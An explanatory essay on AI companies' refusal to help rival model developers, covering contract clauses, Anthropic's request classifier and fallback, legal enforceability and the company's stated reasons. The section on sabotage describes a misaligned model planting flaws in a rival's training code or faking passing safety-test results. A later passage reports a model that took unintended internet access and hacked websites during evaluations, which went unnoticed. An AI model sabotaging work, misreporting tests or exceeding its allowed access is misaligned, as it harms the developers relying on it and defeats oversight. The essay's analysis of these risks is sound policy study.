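# Withholding AI help from rival model developers: the reasons for it, and the problem of those who ignore the terms

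## What does it mean to withhold AI help from rival developers?

Companies that sell access to advanced AI models forbid their customers to use those models to build competing ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both include this ban in their contracts. In June 2026 Anthropic also began to enforce part of its ban inside the product. Software that screens requests now keeps Claude Fable 5, a model released that month, from answering certain questions about how to build large AI systems.

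A typical request might come from an engineer who is training a model on thousands of chips. Progress has slowed sharply, and the logs show most of the chips sitting idle while they wait for data from a few others. The engineer pastes the logs and some code into Claude and asks what is wrong. If the engineer works for a weather service and the model will forecast storms, Anthropic has a paying customer and no reason to object. If the engineer works for a company that plans to sell a competitor to Claude, asking the same question breaks the contract, and a good answer helps build the competitor. The two requests may match word for word, which causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

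A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A rival developer, here, is an organisation that builds, or tries to build, models that compete with those of the company whose model it is using. Rival developers are often good customers. *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026), a round-up of press reports in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports that some Google DeepMind teams were using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in April 2026, including teams that work on Google's Gemini models. Cursor, a coding start-up discussed in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, buys from Anthropic and competes with Claude Code. Competing with Claude Code is different from competing with Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's contract covers both.

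Acceleration means making AI development go faster than it otherwise would, for one developer or for the whole field. Accelerating one developer doesn't always accelerate the field. Help that lets a lagging developer catch up, for example, may not speed up progress at the frontier, at least until the leaders respond to the new competition.

### How a frontier model is built

Anthropic (2026) describes how it makes its current models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text. After every batch, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it is a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training, makes it a usable one. In one common procedure, which Anthropic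 describes in a notice on model training, the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and further training shifts the model towards the responses they preferred. Developers also fine-tune models by training them further on examples of good answers for a particular use, and let them practise in reinforcement-learning environments, where a program sets a task and scores the attempt.

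All of this runs on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. A frontier model is too large for any one chip, so engineers divide the network and its data among very many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. One slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest, which is probably what has happened to the engineer above. Kernels, at the lowest level, are short, heavily tuned programs that each carry out a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on one type of chip.

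Apart from the chips, nearly everything in this account is software, and even chip design is largely done in code. A model that programs well can therefore help at almost any point. It can write the filter that removes duplicate pages from the training text, find the fault in the stalled run, or rewrite a slow kernel, but it cannot supply the chips or the electricity and money to run them.

### What a company can refuse

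Development help is a model's assistance with building another model, and the engineer's question is a clear example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5, gives three examples of the help the company wants to restrict: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and feeds it into a training run), the infrastructure for training across many chips, and accelerator design. A later help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, adds kernels for certain non-standard chips. Neither list mentions post-training, but both lists are only examples, so other kinds of help could also count.

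A company may also refuse to let others distill its model, which means training another model on its outputs so that the other model acquires some of the same abilities. In February 2026, Business Today (2026) reported, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through what Anthropic counted as more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Distillation requires many answers, but the questions can be about anything, such as algebra or tax law, and need not mention AI. Requests for development help are always about how to build a model, and a single answer may be enough.

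OpenAI's published rules treat the two differently. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 bars customers from using its models to prepare training data, build reinforcement-learning environments or supply scores and corrections for models intended as substitutes for its own. Customers may use OpenAI's models for research and software development "within these boundaries". That wording seems to allow the engineer to get help with the stalled run, even at a rival firm. But the permission may be narrower than it looks. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also bars customers, apart from a "Permitted Exception", from using output to develop competing models, and a repaired piece of training code is output.

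The bluntest way to withhold help is to deny a firm or region all access. Anthropic cut off xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in January 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026). Governments can also compel a company to deny access. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected partners, requiring Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone until the start of July. Denying access blocks help with spreadsheets as well as with training code, and it works only as well as the company can identify its customers.

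Many real projects fall near the edge of these categories. For example, a small company that sells software to lawyers might download an open model, meaning one whose trained weights anyone may use, and fine-tune it to review contracts. If its staff ask Claude to correct the fine-tuning script, they are getting development help, but for a model far below the frontier, and Anthropic states that its detectors "narrowly target frontier LLM [large language model] development". If they also use a few thousand of Claude's answers as training examples, they are distilling. Anthropic allows this, according to its help pages, as long as the new model does not compete with its own. A contract reviewer hardly looks like a competitor to Claude, but lawyers can also use Claude to review contracts, and Anthropic tests its models on legal work. OpenAI's wording seems riskier for the company. If the company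 trained the small model so that it could stop paying OpenAI for the same task, it would struggle to deny that it intended the model as a substitute.

Small developers noticed the problem quickly. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Jonathon Ready (2026) describes a travel app for which he trained his own reranker (a model that reorders search results) and embedding model (which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings). He also fine-tunes CLIP, a model that links images with text and that he counts among the frontier research projects of five years ago. He complains that techniques once confined to AI laboratories have become ordinary product work, while Anthropic drew no clear line between product work and frontier research. This complaint is stronger against a rule based on technique than against one based on scale, since a travel app's models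 are not trained on thousands of chips.

### Contract and safeguard

A company can enforce any of these refusals in two ways. The older one is the terms of service, the contract a customer accepts in order to use the model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". This is a competing-use clause. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service, and Anthropic may suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the clause.

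The clause doesn't change how the model behaves. If the rival's engineer ignores it, Claude answers in full until Anthropic notices something, gathers enough evidence to form a reasonable belief and closes the account. Detection is hard even when the rival needs answers in bulk. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning for use in training. The campaign began at low volume on 1 July 2026 and peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 suspect requests from more than 4,000 accounts. That is about four requests per account, few enough for each to pass as an ordinary user. OpenAI had fully shut down the activity by 28 July, four weeks after it started. A lone engineer seeking help with a stalled training run would leave much less evidence to detect.

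One strength of a contract is that it can restrict use by purpose. Even if the weather service and the rival send identical questions, the clause forbids only the rival's, because it depends on what the customer is building.

A safeguard is a technical measure in the product that blocks, reroutes or weakens certain help, whatever the user has agreed to. Anthropic's safeguard for Fable 5 relies on a classifier, an automated detector that sorts requests into those to be answered and those to be stopped. The classifier checks every request, and it checks everything the model takes in, including attached files and web search results. The engineer's pasted logs could therefore set it off even if the typed question were harmless. In Anthropic's own apps a flagged request then goes to a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user, and this is known as fallback. Software developers who connect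 to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. With fallback in place the engineer still receives an answer, and a fairly good one. What Anthropic withholds is the difference between its stronger model and its weaker one. (At launch Anthropic used a hidden safeguard, one that lowers the quality of help without telling the user, and it gave this up within two days.)

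A classifier has the opposite weakness to a contract. It works from the text of a request and has no direct information about its purpose, so it may well stop the weather service's engineer. That would be a false positive, a permitted request flagged by mistake. In its technical documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic concedes that benign machine-learning work can trigger the classifier, but reports low volumes of such errors as of September 2026. The classifiers for other subjects had more trouble at first. When the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the model's first days, it got the weaker model instead, as reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The reverse error occurs when a rival's engineer words a question so blandly that the classifier lets it through. A stricter setting catches more rivals but also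 stops more people whose requests are permitted. At launch, Anthropic chose strictness, putting "robustness and coverage" ahead of precision so it could release the model sooner.

The reason for accepting such errors is that a contractual ban obeyed only by honest developers may leave the help with those the company most wanted to stop. Two reports from June 2026 show how this could happen. Meta was restricting its staff's use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in building AI models, which Huxiu attributes to a wish to avoid legal and competitive trouble. Meanwhile, WinBuzzer relayed unproven allegations that xAI kept training on Claude's outputs after it was cut off, using personal accounts and another company's coding service. The cases differ, since the xAI allegation concerns distillation and Meta's rule covers model-building more broadly. But if both reports are accurate,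 Meta gave up some of the help because it took the terms seriously, while xAI kept it by ignoring them. Anthropic justified its safeguard on this ground, writing that enforcement through classifiers "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

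## What do the terms of service forbid, and how are they enforced?

Most large AI companies have a competing-use clause, but some are much broader than others. The narrowest forbid customers only to use a model's outputs to build rival models. Others forbid any use of the service for that purpose, and Anthropic's and xAI's also forbid using it to build rival products that aren't models. Henderson and Lemley (2025) collected many of these clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, which examines whether courts would enforce them. xAI's wording appears in *Prohibition On Competing Model Development*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' terms. Individuals who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), while businesses accept the commercial terms quoted above.

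| Contract | What the customer may not use | What the customer may not build with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | Any part of the service | Competing products or services, "including" any machine-learning model |
| Anthropic, commercial (undated) | Any part of the service | Competing products or services, including competing AI models |
| OpenAI (March 2023) | Outputs | Models that compete with OpenAI |
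| Google, Gemini API (February 2025) | Any part of the service | Models that compete with the service |
| xAI, consumer (May 2026) | The service or any output | Models or services that compete with xAI |
| Microsoft Services Agreement (July 2024) | The AI services or data from them | Any other AI service, competing or not |

The OpenAI entry is old, but the company's 2025 business agreement, mentioned above, keeps the same two limits.

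A clause that covers only a model's outputs is broader than it seems, because advice is output just as repaired code is. The limit might protect engineers who learn from an explanation and then write their own code, though mainly because nobody could show where the idea came from.

The more important difference is that Anthropic's clause covers rival products, not only rival models. A start-up that sells an accounting assistant doesn't build a rival model, so OpenAI's and Google's clauses don't apply to it, but Anthropic's could if Anthropic sold an accounting assistant too.

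Consumer and business terms can also differ within one company. xAI's consumer clause covers only models and services that compete with xAI, while its enterprise terms also bar products merely "similar to" its services. Anthropic's consumer clause is broader than its business clause. Anthropic repeats the business clause in its terms for schools and has applied it to customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

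Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model anyone could download, barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead asked developers to start the names of derived models with "Llama".

### Does Anthropic's consumer clause ban all machine learning?

The consumer clause forbids customers to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". When the Fable 5 safeguards led AI researchers to reread the contract in June 2026, some complained that the clause, read literally, forbids training any machine-learning model. On that reading, a student who asked Claude for help with a spam filter would be in breach.

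The complaint depends on how the word "including" is read. If everything listed after it counts as competing, then training a spam filter competes with Anthropic by definition. If the list only illustrates the general ban, a model has to compete with Claude before the clause applies. The phrase "competing AI models" in the commercial terms can support either reading, because Anthropic may have meant the narrower rule all along, or it may have known how to write that rule and chosen not to for consumers.

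Courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the party that drafted the contract, which would help the student. Business customers have given up that argument, because they agree in Anthropic's terms that neither side counts as the drafter. The wording was already in Anthropic's consumer terms of February 2024, years before the present dispute, so it can't have been a response to what Fable 5 can do.

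Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives a milder but inconsistent interpretation of the terms. It lists models that customers may train, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and search. But it also requires written permission to train or develop any AI model, and it prohibits "using Outputs as training targets". A training target is the answer that a new model learns to reproduce. If a shop has Claude label ten thousand reviews as positive or negative and then trains a small classifier on the labels, those labels are training targets. The page therefore appears to both permit and forbid the classifier.

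I would guess that the main effect of reading the clause literally is to let Anthropic choose whom to enforce it against, because it would cover nearly everyone who works in machine learning. It probably has little effect on the student or the shop, since Anthropic gains nothing by pursuing them.

### Three hard cases

A university lab that trains a small language model to study how such models learn grammar might ask Claude for help with the training code. Google's and OpenAI's clauses allow this as long as the lab's model doesn't compete with theirs. Anthropic's commercial clause probably allows it too, but the company's help page prohibits models "designed for open-ended text generation", which describes nearly every language model, however small. Anthropic's consumer clause, read literally, forbids the project. A doctoral student might therefore comply with the terms when asking a question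 from the lab's business account but break them when asking the same question from a personal one.

A lab can also produce a competitor without selling anything. In 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on answers from ChatGPT. Alpaca behaved much like ChatGPT but was a fraction of the size. According to Henderson and Lemley, many similar datasets and models followed, including one called GPT4All. None of the clauses in the table specifies whether a free research model "competes" with a paid service.

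Suppose the software firm builds a tool for drafting insurance claims with Claude's help, and two years later Anthropic launches its first such product. From then on, using Claude to fix and extend the tool looks like building a competing product, even though the firm didn't set out to build one. Anthropic makes an exception for uses it has expressly approved, so a prudent firm would ask for approval at the start. It shouldn't rely on Anthropic's two years of silence, because the contract provides that a delay in exercising a right doesn't waive it. The firm would be much safer using OpenAI or Google, since their clauses concern only models.

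Large customers may have better terms than these. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the use policies of 30 developers and noted that the developers also negotiate custom contracts with the firms that distribute their models. It is unclear how far those contracts change the public rules. The insurance-software firm could therefore be bound by a clause that a bigger competitor has negotiated out of its own contract.

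The last case is a safety researcher who trains a model to behave badly, say by hiding a goal from its users, to test whether auditors can find the fault. Nobody would buy such a model, so it doesn't compete with anything. However, it does generate open-ended text, and the researcher may well train it on Claude's outputs, both of which conflict with the help page. The prohibited list makes no exception for good purposes. Such gaps are common. In a post under the same title as his paper, Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their use policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such an exemption.

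### From warning to lawsuit

A company that suspects a breach can respond with anything from a warning to a lawsuit, though it generally needs to know more before taking stronger action. It can warn an account holder on suspicion alone. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick one of its models into revealing its hidden reasoning.

Anthropic can suspend a business account only if it has the reasonable belief described above. It must also make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it isn't liable for losses the suspension causes. To end the contract for breach, Anthropic must describe the breach in a notice and give the customer 30 days to fix it. But it can also end any business contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it can stop serving a customer it has identified as a rival without proving what the rival did. Individuals have even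 less protection, since Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw a consumer's access at any time without notice, though users can appeal.

To sue, the company has to identify the firm behind the account, show that the firm accepted the terms, and connect the model's answers to something the firm built. Anthropic's business terms also require disputes to go through 45 days of informal talks and then private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin.

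Even a complete victory might not be worth much. The business terms cap each side's damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost profits. If a rival spent $2 million on Claude in a year and used it to build a model that took $200 million of Anthropic's business, Anthropic could normally recover at most $2 million. (The cap doesn't apply to certain claims that outsiders bring, for which a customer who broke the clause must compensate Anthropic.)

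The consumer terms contain no such cap on the user's liability. They limit what Anthropic owes the user but make the user liable for Anthropic's losses from a breach, including lawyers' fees. On paper, a hobbyist who trains a forbidden model from a personal account faces more liability than a corporate rival with a business contract.

Anthropic could also ask a court for an injunction. An order to stop using Claude would do little that closing the account doesn't already do. Barring the rival from selling its model would be a much stronger remedy, but a judge seems very unlikely to take an entire model off the market because Claude had fixed one of its training scripts.

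Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use any of these remedies. Klyman reports that of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their use policies and two gave users a justification when they enforced them.

### Would the clause hold up?

A company suing for breach of its terms must first show that a contract exists, which should be straightforward for account holders. US courts usually enforce terms that a user had to accept by clicking, and Anthropic requires acceptance before anyone can open a Claude account. Courts are more skeptical of terms that merely appear near a sign-in button, and they generally refuse to enforce terms that a visitor would have had to search for.

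Copyright would give the company a stronger claim because it binds even people who never agreed to the terms. But Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models produce. A US appeals court ruling from March 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, supports this argument by holding that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The companies also tend to give away any rights they have. Anthropic, for example, assigns its rights in the outputs, "if any", to business customers on condition that they comply with its terms. A rival that broke the terms might lose that assignment, but the loss would matter only if Anthropic had rights to assign.

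The weakness of copyright can also undermine the contract, through a doctrine called preemption. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contracts fall under state law. Federal law may override a contract claim that only recreates a copyright Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to a copyright, which lets nearly all such claims survive. The Second Circuit took the opposite view in 2022, after Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim was in substance an attempt to control copying.

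A California case went further. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. In 2024 Judge William Alsup ruled that X's terms would create a private copyright system that conflicts with the one Congress enacted. Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning closely fits bans on training with a model's outputs. Such a ban gives the company control over text it doesn't own and has told users is theirs. It also denies rivals the fair-use argument that AI companies themselves rely on when they train on other people's writing.

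This matters to Anthropic in particular because its business terms apply California law to customers outside Europe. But one district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Alsup distinguished mass-market terms from contracts that sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. His reasoning would be less useful to a large developer with a negotiated agreement.

The argument also seems weaker for development help than for distillation. A firm that trains on a million of Claude's answers is copying text, but an engineer who asks why a training run has stalled is using a service, and a court could treat a ban on that use as something other than a disguised copyright. Henderson and Lemley allow for this possibility when they discuss bans on harmful uses, some of which they expect to survive because those bans aren't really about copying. They are much less sympathetic to bans on competing,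 which raise separate objections under competition law.

Preemption aside, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival that never accepted the terms trains on them, the rival hasn't breached the contract. The same problem arises when a consultant uses Claude to speed up a client's training code. Anthropic's terms forbid supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing product, so the consultant is in breach, but the client may never have accepted the terms.

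When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no AI company that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, though private arbitration could have hidden a few attempts. They advise companies to rely more on technical measures and less on doubtful contracts, although they also describe existing technical safeguards as brittle.

Legal scholars have since proposed different ways to handle these contracts. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, treats them as a workaround that companies use to allocate the learning that comes out of AI systems, and offers courts a framework for judging them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties make sense if bad terms have effects even when no court would uphold them, which they probably do. Klyman observes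 that most companies and users aren't bad actors and may follow a clear policy despite gaps in enforcement.

### Customers who lost access

In practice, companies have relied on refusing service to enforce their terms. In the best-known case, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry and that it was disappointed, since its own models remained available to Anthropic. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

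The exception can be hard to apply, because a benchmark that compares Claude's programming with GPT's serves the public but also shows OpenAI where its model falls short. Anthropic was in effect accepting that the public benefit justified giving a competitor some help.

OpenAI decided in August 2026 to end Cursor's access after SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor. A change of owner is public, so a supplier can respond to it without investigating how anyone has used its service. However, ending access for this reason may cut off many programmers who have nothing to do with the new owner's models.

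Even a customer that has lost its access may find another way in, as xAI allegedly did after Anthropic removed it.

### Who is behind an account?

Suppliers could recognise OpenAI, Cursor and xAI as customers, but they know much less about who is behind most accounts. A personal account has an email address, a payment method and a history of questions, none of which has to show who the user works for. An engineer at a rival laboratory can sign up at home, and a contractor can use the name of a small consultancy with dozens of clients.

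Intermediaries make rival developers even harder to identify. A company that sells a coding tool may forward requests from thousands of programmers to Claude under its own account. Anthropic holds the account owner responsible for all activity on the account and may suspend it over one user's actions. But suspending the account to stop one rival engineer would also cut off Claude for everyone else who uses the tool. Blocking only that engineer depends on the tool company's records and its willingness to check them.

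Anthropic has the right to check who its business customers are and how they use its services, but these checks work best on customers who answer honestly. Reading customers' requests might reveal more, but the requests could contain confidential material, and Henderson and Lemley point to the risk to privacy. Campaigns that spread requests across false accounts are designed to defeat both methods.

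Even a verified name may not show whether a user is breaking the terms. An engineer at Google could be asking for help with Gemini, a weather model, or meeting-room scheduling software, and Anthropic would see the same employer in each case.

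## Why would a company refuse to help rivals build frontier models?

A company that turns away rival developers loses some of its best customers, and it can seldom be sure that it has identified the rivals correctly. Anthropic has given several reasons for doing so anyway. Two concern the speed of AI development, one concerns national security, and another appears only as a side benefit in a risk assessment. There is also an obvious commercial reason, which the company has discussed less. The differences matter because each reason would justify a different rule. For example, Anthropic could keep helping careful developers if it feared only careless ones, but it would refuse both if it mainly wanted to stay ahead.

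### Rivals with weaker safeguards

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic traces its safeguard on help with model development to a concern it raised four months earlier, in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The report assesses whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. Anthropic judged the direct risks to be low but added a caveat about "acceleration dynamics". However safe its own models are, the company may be speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

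Commensurate safeguards are protections that match the dangers of the model. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, its developer needs filters that stop such conversations, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model and running it without the filters. A second developer that builds an equally capable model without either precaution creates a danger that Anthropic's filters can't reduce.

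This justifies a refusal only if Claude's help would speed the rival up meaningfully compared with what the rival could get elsewhere. If a careless developer would have reached the same point a week later without Claude, refusing achieves very little. The rival's model must also become capable enough to be dangerous, and the rival's protections must be worse than those of whoever would otherwise have got there first.

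The February report lists several ways Anthropic might speed up other developers: distillation, leaks of intellectual property, and rivals working out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. It also mentions broader effects, such as showing investors that AI is profitable and reserving computing power, which encourages suppliers to build more. Oddly, it doesn't list development help, such as Claude repairing an engineer's stalled training run. Anthropic extended its argument to that kind of help in June.

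The August 2026 risk report seems to have closed this gap between the argument and the restriction, though the argument's logic hasn't changed. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report's list of ways Anthropic speeds up others now includes developers who use Claude to advance their own AI work in breach of the terms. The report also separately discusses distillation, based on the same worry that a copy may keep a model's dangerous abilities but lose its safeguards.

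A company that followed this reasoning strictly would refuse to help only developers with weak protections who were working on models capable enough to need strong ones. It would help a rival whose filters and security were as good as its own. It would even let Claude help a careless rival with some things, such as fixing a broken bioweapons filter, because refusing would make everyone less safe.

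However, the word "necessarily" limits Anthropic's claim to saying that it can't count on its rivals to have safeguards, not that they lack them. On that reading, a rival would have to show that it was careful before it got help, and a broad ban might be defensible as long as nobody could check.

### The pace of the whole field

The system card also mentions a broader concern about speeding up AI development overall. Even if every developer had excellent safeguards, researchers and governments might need more time than rapid progress would give them. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

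A company would refuse because faster AI progress, according to a footnote in the February report, leaves researchers less time with models that are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet dangerous. It also gives developers fewer rounds of trial and error to improve their safeguards, and the public less time to understand and regulate AI.

But Anthropic also lists ways speed might reduce risk. It could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Developers might also be more likely to build very advanced AI with something like today's methods, which Anthropic thinks mostly avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. And advanced AI might arrive before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful. If a breakthrough came when the world had ten times as many chips, its owner could run roughly ten times as many copies of the AI from the first day, which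 could make the change more sudden and the imbalance of power larger.

Anthropic concluded in February that it wasn't obvious whether accelerating AI development raises or lowers risk overall. That is a weak basis for a restriction, since a company that doesn't know whether faster development is harmful can't know whether slowing its rivals would help. The best defence is probably that a company can lift a restriction later but can't undo progress. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it applies just as much to Anthropic's own research.

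If a company refused out of concern about the pace of AI progress, it would have no reason to exempt any developer, because careful rivals advance the frontier just as careless ones do, and so does Anthropic. The refusals would cover anything that advances the frontier, including post-training and reinforcement-learning environments, which Anthropic's published examples leave out. They would matter less for a lagging developer that is repeating what the leaders did a year ago.

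### Sabotage inside a rival's laboratory

A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer and users would reject. Anthropic tracks eight pathways by which a misaligned Claude could raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Most concern Claude's work inside Anthropic, but Pathway 7 concerns its work inside other organisations that have the resources to train frontier models.

If a rival gave Claude access to its training code and asked it to run safety tests, a misaligned Claude could plant a subtle flaw in the code, or run a test badly and report that the new model had passed. The rival would then unknowingly release a flawed model, and the damage might appear much later, in a product that doesn't carry Anthropic's name.

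The Fable 5 system card gives three reasons to think this risk is small. Anthropic rates two as moderate and one as weak.

The first moderate factor is that Claude probably has no inclination to sabotage anyone, though there is little evidence about rivals in particular. Anthropic ran what it calls "very lightweight assessments" and found no sign that Claude would behave very differently when working for another developer. In those tests, its models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders more favourably than other developers, but not to the point of undermining those developers. However, when outside testers placed Mythos 5 partway through a task whose earlier steps aimed to compromise research, it carried on more often than previous models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written those earlier steps for the model.

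The other moderate factor is limited deployment. Most of the danger comes from use by frontier developers, but Anthropic's terms forbid them to use Claude for this work, and Anthropic says the new safeguards give them less incentive to use Fable 5 for significant AI research. The weak factor is monitoring. Anthropic can see much less of what Claude does at other companies, but it thinks people there would probably notice steps towards serious harm.

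The least convincing part of this argument is its reliance on the terms, which limit deployment only if developers obey them. In February, Anthropic expected some frontier developers to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6. That use doesn't necessarily break the terms, since AI companies also have work other than building models, such as running payroll and websites. But Google DeepMind's Gemini teams, which build a rival model, were reportedly using Claude Code in April.

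The sabotage argument is weaker still because, in Anthropic's apps, flagged requests are answered by Opus 4.8, another Claude model that could also be misaligned. A company that mainly feared sabotage would refuse outright. Even then, the rival would probably use another developer's model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaves better in its tests than other companies' models do. If so, driving a rival away from Claude could make sabotage at the rival more likely, although Claude would no longer be responsible.

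Anthropic presents the safeguard as something that happens to reduce the Pathway 7 risk, not as a measure motivated by it. But the case has become somewhat stronger since June. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it kept the new rating in September's system card for Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. If Anthropic could miss that in its own systems, it is harder to assume that a rival's staff would spot something subtler in theirs.

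This reason would apply to careful and careless frontier developers alike, but mostly to research that Claude does with little supervision. An engineer who reads Claude's explanation of a stalled run and then fixes the fault herself takes on very little of this risk. Safety research would be among the worst tasks to hand over to Claude, because sabotage there could hide every other problem. If the concern is weak safeguards instead, safety research is the first thing Anthropic should want to help with.

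### Chips, software and adversary states

After the launch, Anthropic gave the press a different reason. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the optimised software that runs them, and that the safeguards are meant to stop Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising chips adversaries have developed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune).

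The argument depends on software being a partial substitute for hardware. Suppose a Chinese company can't buy the best American chips and builds one that is 60% as fast on paper. If poorly written kernels keep the chip busy only 30% of the time, the company gets 18% of the best chip's maximum speed. If Claude helps rewrite the kernels so that the chip is busy 60% of the time, the figure rises to 36%. The company has in effect doubled its supply of chips without building any more of them. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic explains why a government that restricts chip exports might also care about kernels.)

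A company acting for this reason alone would judge customers by their country and ignore their safety records. It would refuse a scrupulous laboratory in Beijing and help a reckless one in Texas. It might even want to speed up the American laboratory to widen the lead, which conflicts directly with the concern about overall pace.

This reason best explains some details of the restriction. Anthropic's published examples include accelerator design and kernels for non-standard chips, which have little to do with how carefully a developer tests its models.

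The safeguard is a crude tool for this purpose, though. Anthropic already restricts access by region, so the classifier mainly adds a second barrier for people who have got past those restrictions. Because the classifier can't detect where users are from, an American start-up that asks for help designing a new accelerator may lose access to Fable 5's best work, even though the chip would add to the lead Anthropic wants to protect.

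### Protecting the investment and the lead

The Fable 5 system card doesn't mention profit as a reason for the safeguard. The company came closer to giving that reason when it pointed Fortune to its ban on building competing AI systems and called such bans standard across the industry. This makes the ban ordinary but doesn't explain its purpose.

The commercial argument is that a developer spends a great deal on training a frontier model, which a rival can then use for the price of a subscription or a metered bill. If the model's advice lets the rival skip a year of failed experiments, much of the benefit of that spending goes to a competitor. A company that expects this has less reason to spend the money. But the company is paid for the help, and firms in many industries sell to their competitors. Refusing makes commercial sense only when the expected loss to competition exceeds the fees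 and the rival can't buy similar help elsewhere.

Commercial interest probably plays a part. The competing-use clause covers rival accounting software, which poses no risk of catastrophe. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that Anthropic, by then valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the same month it released Fable 5. A company preparing to sell shares would like investors to believe that competitors can't use its product to catch up. This evidence is circumstantial, and companies with good safety reasons also go public.

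Some evidence also counts against a purely commercial explanation. Claude Code competes directly with other companies' programming tools, so a safeguard meant only to protect revenue might have started by blocking work on those tools. Anthropic instead aimed the safeguard at the construction of very large models, and its classifier does not stop people from building rival coding tools. A cynic could answer that blocking work on software tools would have angered too many paying programmers.

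A company whose only reason was commercial would refuse every competitor, however careful. A careful rival might even be the bigger threat, since banks and governments prefer suppliers they can trust. The company would have little reason to refuse a university laboratory with nothing to sell.

### Comparing the reasons with the restriction

Anthropic's contract bars competitors of any size, while its safeguard blocks a narrower range of work no matter who requests it. Both apply regardless of how careful a developer is, but neither prevents Anthropic's own researchers from using Claude to build the next Claude.

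| Reason | Whom Anthropic would refuse | For which work | Would a careful rival be exempt? | Fit with the actual restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | Developers whose protections don't match their models | Making dangerous models more capable, but not making them safer | Yes | Poor, unless nobody can check who is careful |
| Pace of the field | Everyone at the frontier, including itself | Anything that advances the frontier | No | Good for outsiders, but Anthropic exempts itself |
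| Sabotage | Other frontier developers | Research that Claude does with little supervision | No | Partial, because flagged requests still go to a Claude model |
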